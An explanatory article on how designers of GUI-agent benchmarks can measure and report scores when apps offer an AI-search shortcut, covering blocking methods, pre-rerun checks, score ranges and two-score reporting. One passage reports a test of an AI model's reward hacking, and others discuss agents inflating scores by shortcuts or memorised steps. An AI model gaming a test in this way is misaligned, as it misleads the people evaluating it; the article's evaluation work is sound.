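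This kind of query limit has side effects. For example, it might reject a legitimate product name that contains a number, and the rejection message could hint to the agent to use the filters. The rerun would then measure the effect of the hint as well as the loss of AI search.

Installing an older version of the app can change much more than the search. *OpenApps* (2025) tested agents on the same tasks in different versions of six simple apps, varying their appearance and content. One small model, Kimi-VL-3B, averaged 63% in one version and 4% in another. With differences that large, a lower score in an older travel app would be weak evidence of AI search's effect.

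A simulated app offers the most control. Its developers could build two versions with identical screens and data, one that uses a language model to interpret requests and one that only matches keywords. Comparing an agent's scores on the two versions would show how much that AI search helps, though the real app's search might be better or worse.

Telling the agent not to use AI search is the weakest way to block it. In one *BAITBENCH* test, a prompt that drew attention to valid methods reduced Claude Opus 4.6's reward hacking by only 5.6 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 10.6). An explicit ban might work better, but the designer would still have to check the logs, as with the ban on Google.

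Any method of blocking the shortcut needs two checks before the rerun. First, typing the whole request by hand should no longer produce results that meet all the conditions. Second, a person should be able to complete every task through the remaining interface, using only the actions available to the agent. If the block has accidentally broken the date picker, the resulting failures will look like evidence that the original score was inflated. Tran and colleagues required the second check for all 520 of their task-app combinations.

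### When AI search can't be blocked

If none of these methods works, the logs can still give a rough range. In the invented example, the agent's interface-only score would be 31% if it failed every task where it had used the shortcut, and 56% if it solved them all. The designer could report both figures and the 50 successes that used the shortcut. The true score could lie slightly outside this range, because blocking AI search might also change other runs.

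Checking some of the 50 runs by hand can't narrow the range much. A reviewer can see that the agent skipped the date picker, but not whether the agent could have used it. A separate set of short tasks that explicitly require date pickers and filters would give some evidence of whether the agent can use them. If it passes nearly all of these tasks, the true score is more likely to be near the top of the range.

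Another option is to compare the agent with one that rarely puts task details into search boxes. Suppose this second agent scores 15 points higher in apps with AI search than in other apps, and the tested agent's gap is 35 points. The extra 20 points would estimate the effect of AI search in those apps.

That estimate assumes the other differences between the apps affect both agents equally, which is doubtful. Tran and colleagues found that, on tasks inherited from AndroidWorld, moving to new apps lowered one agent's score by 2.6 points and another's by 29.0. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding whether a rerun is worth the effort than for correcting a published score.

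### Publishing two scores

Even with a precise correction, a benchmark should report both the higher and lower scores, because some users will have AI search in their apps and others won't. In the example, it would report 56% and 43%, just as *MAS-Bench* reports results for agents with and without its ready-made shortcuts.

The two scores can also rank agents differently, as they did in that benchmark, and a single leaderboard column would hide this. The score with every route open needs a date and a list of app versions, because an update can add AI search to more apps. The interface-only score should be more stable if the designer blocks the new feature too.

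Blocking in-app search doesn't remove every kind of score inflation. D'Oro and colleagues wrote a small program that repeats the recorded actions of a successful run without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, it scored 71.1%, slightly more than the 70.6% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, whose runs it replayed. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the program scored 6.9% and the model scored 45.7%.

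An agent that has memorised the steps for one date picker could also earn a high interface-only score without being able to use an unfamiliar date picker. The designer can make this less likely by changing the city, dates and starting screen for each new agent, while keeping them the same for that agent's two runs.
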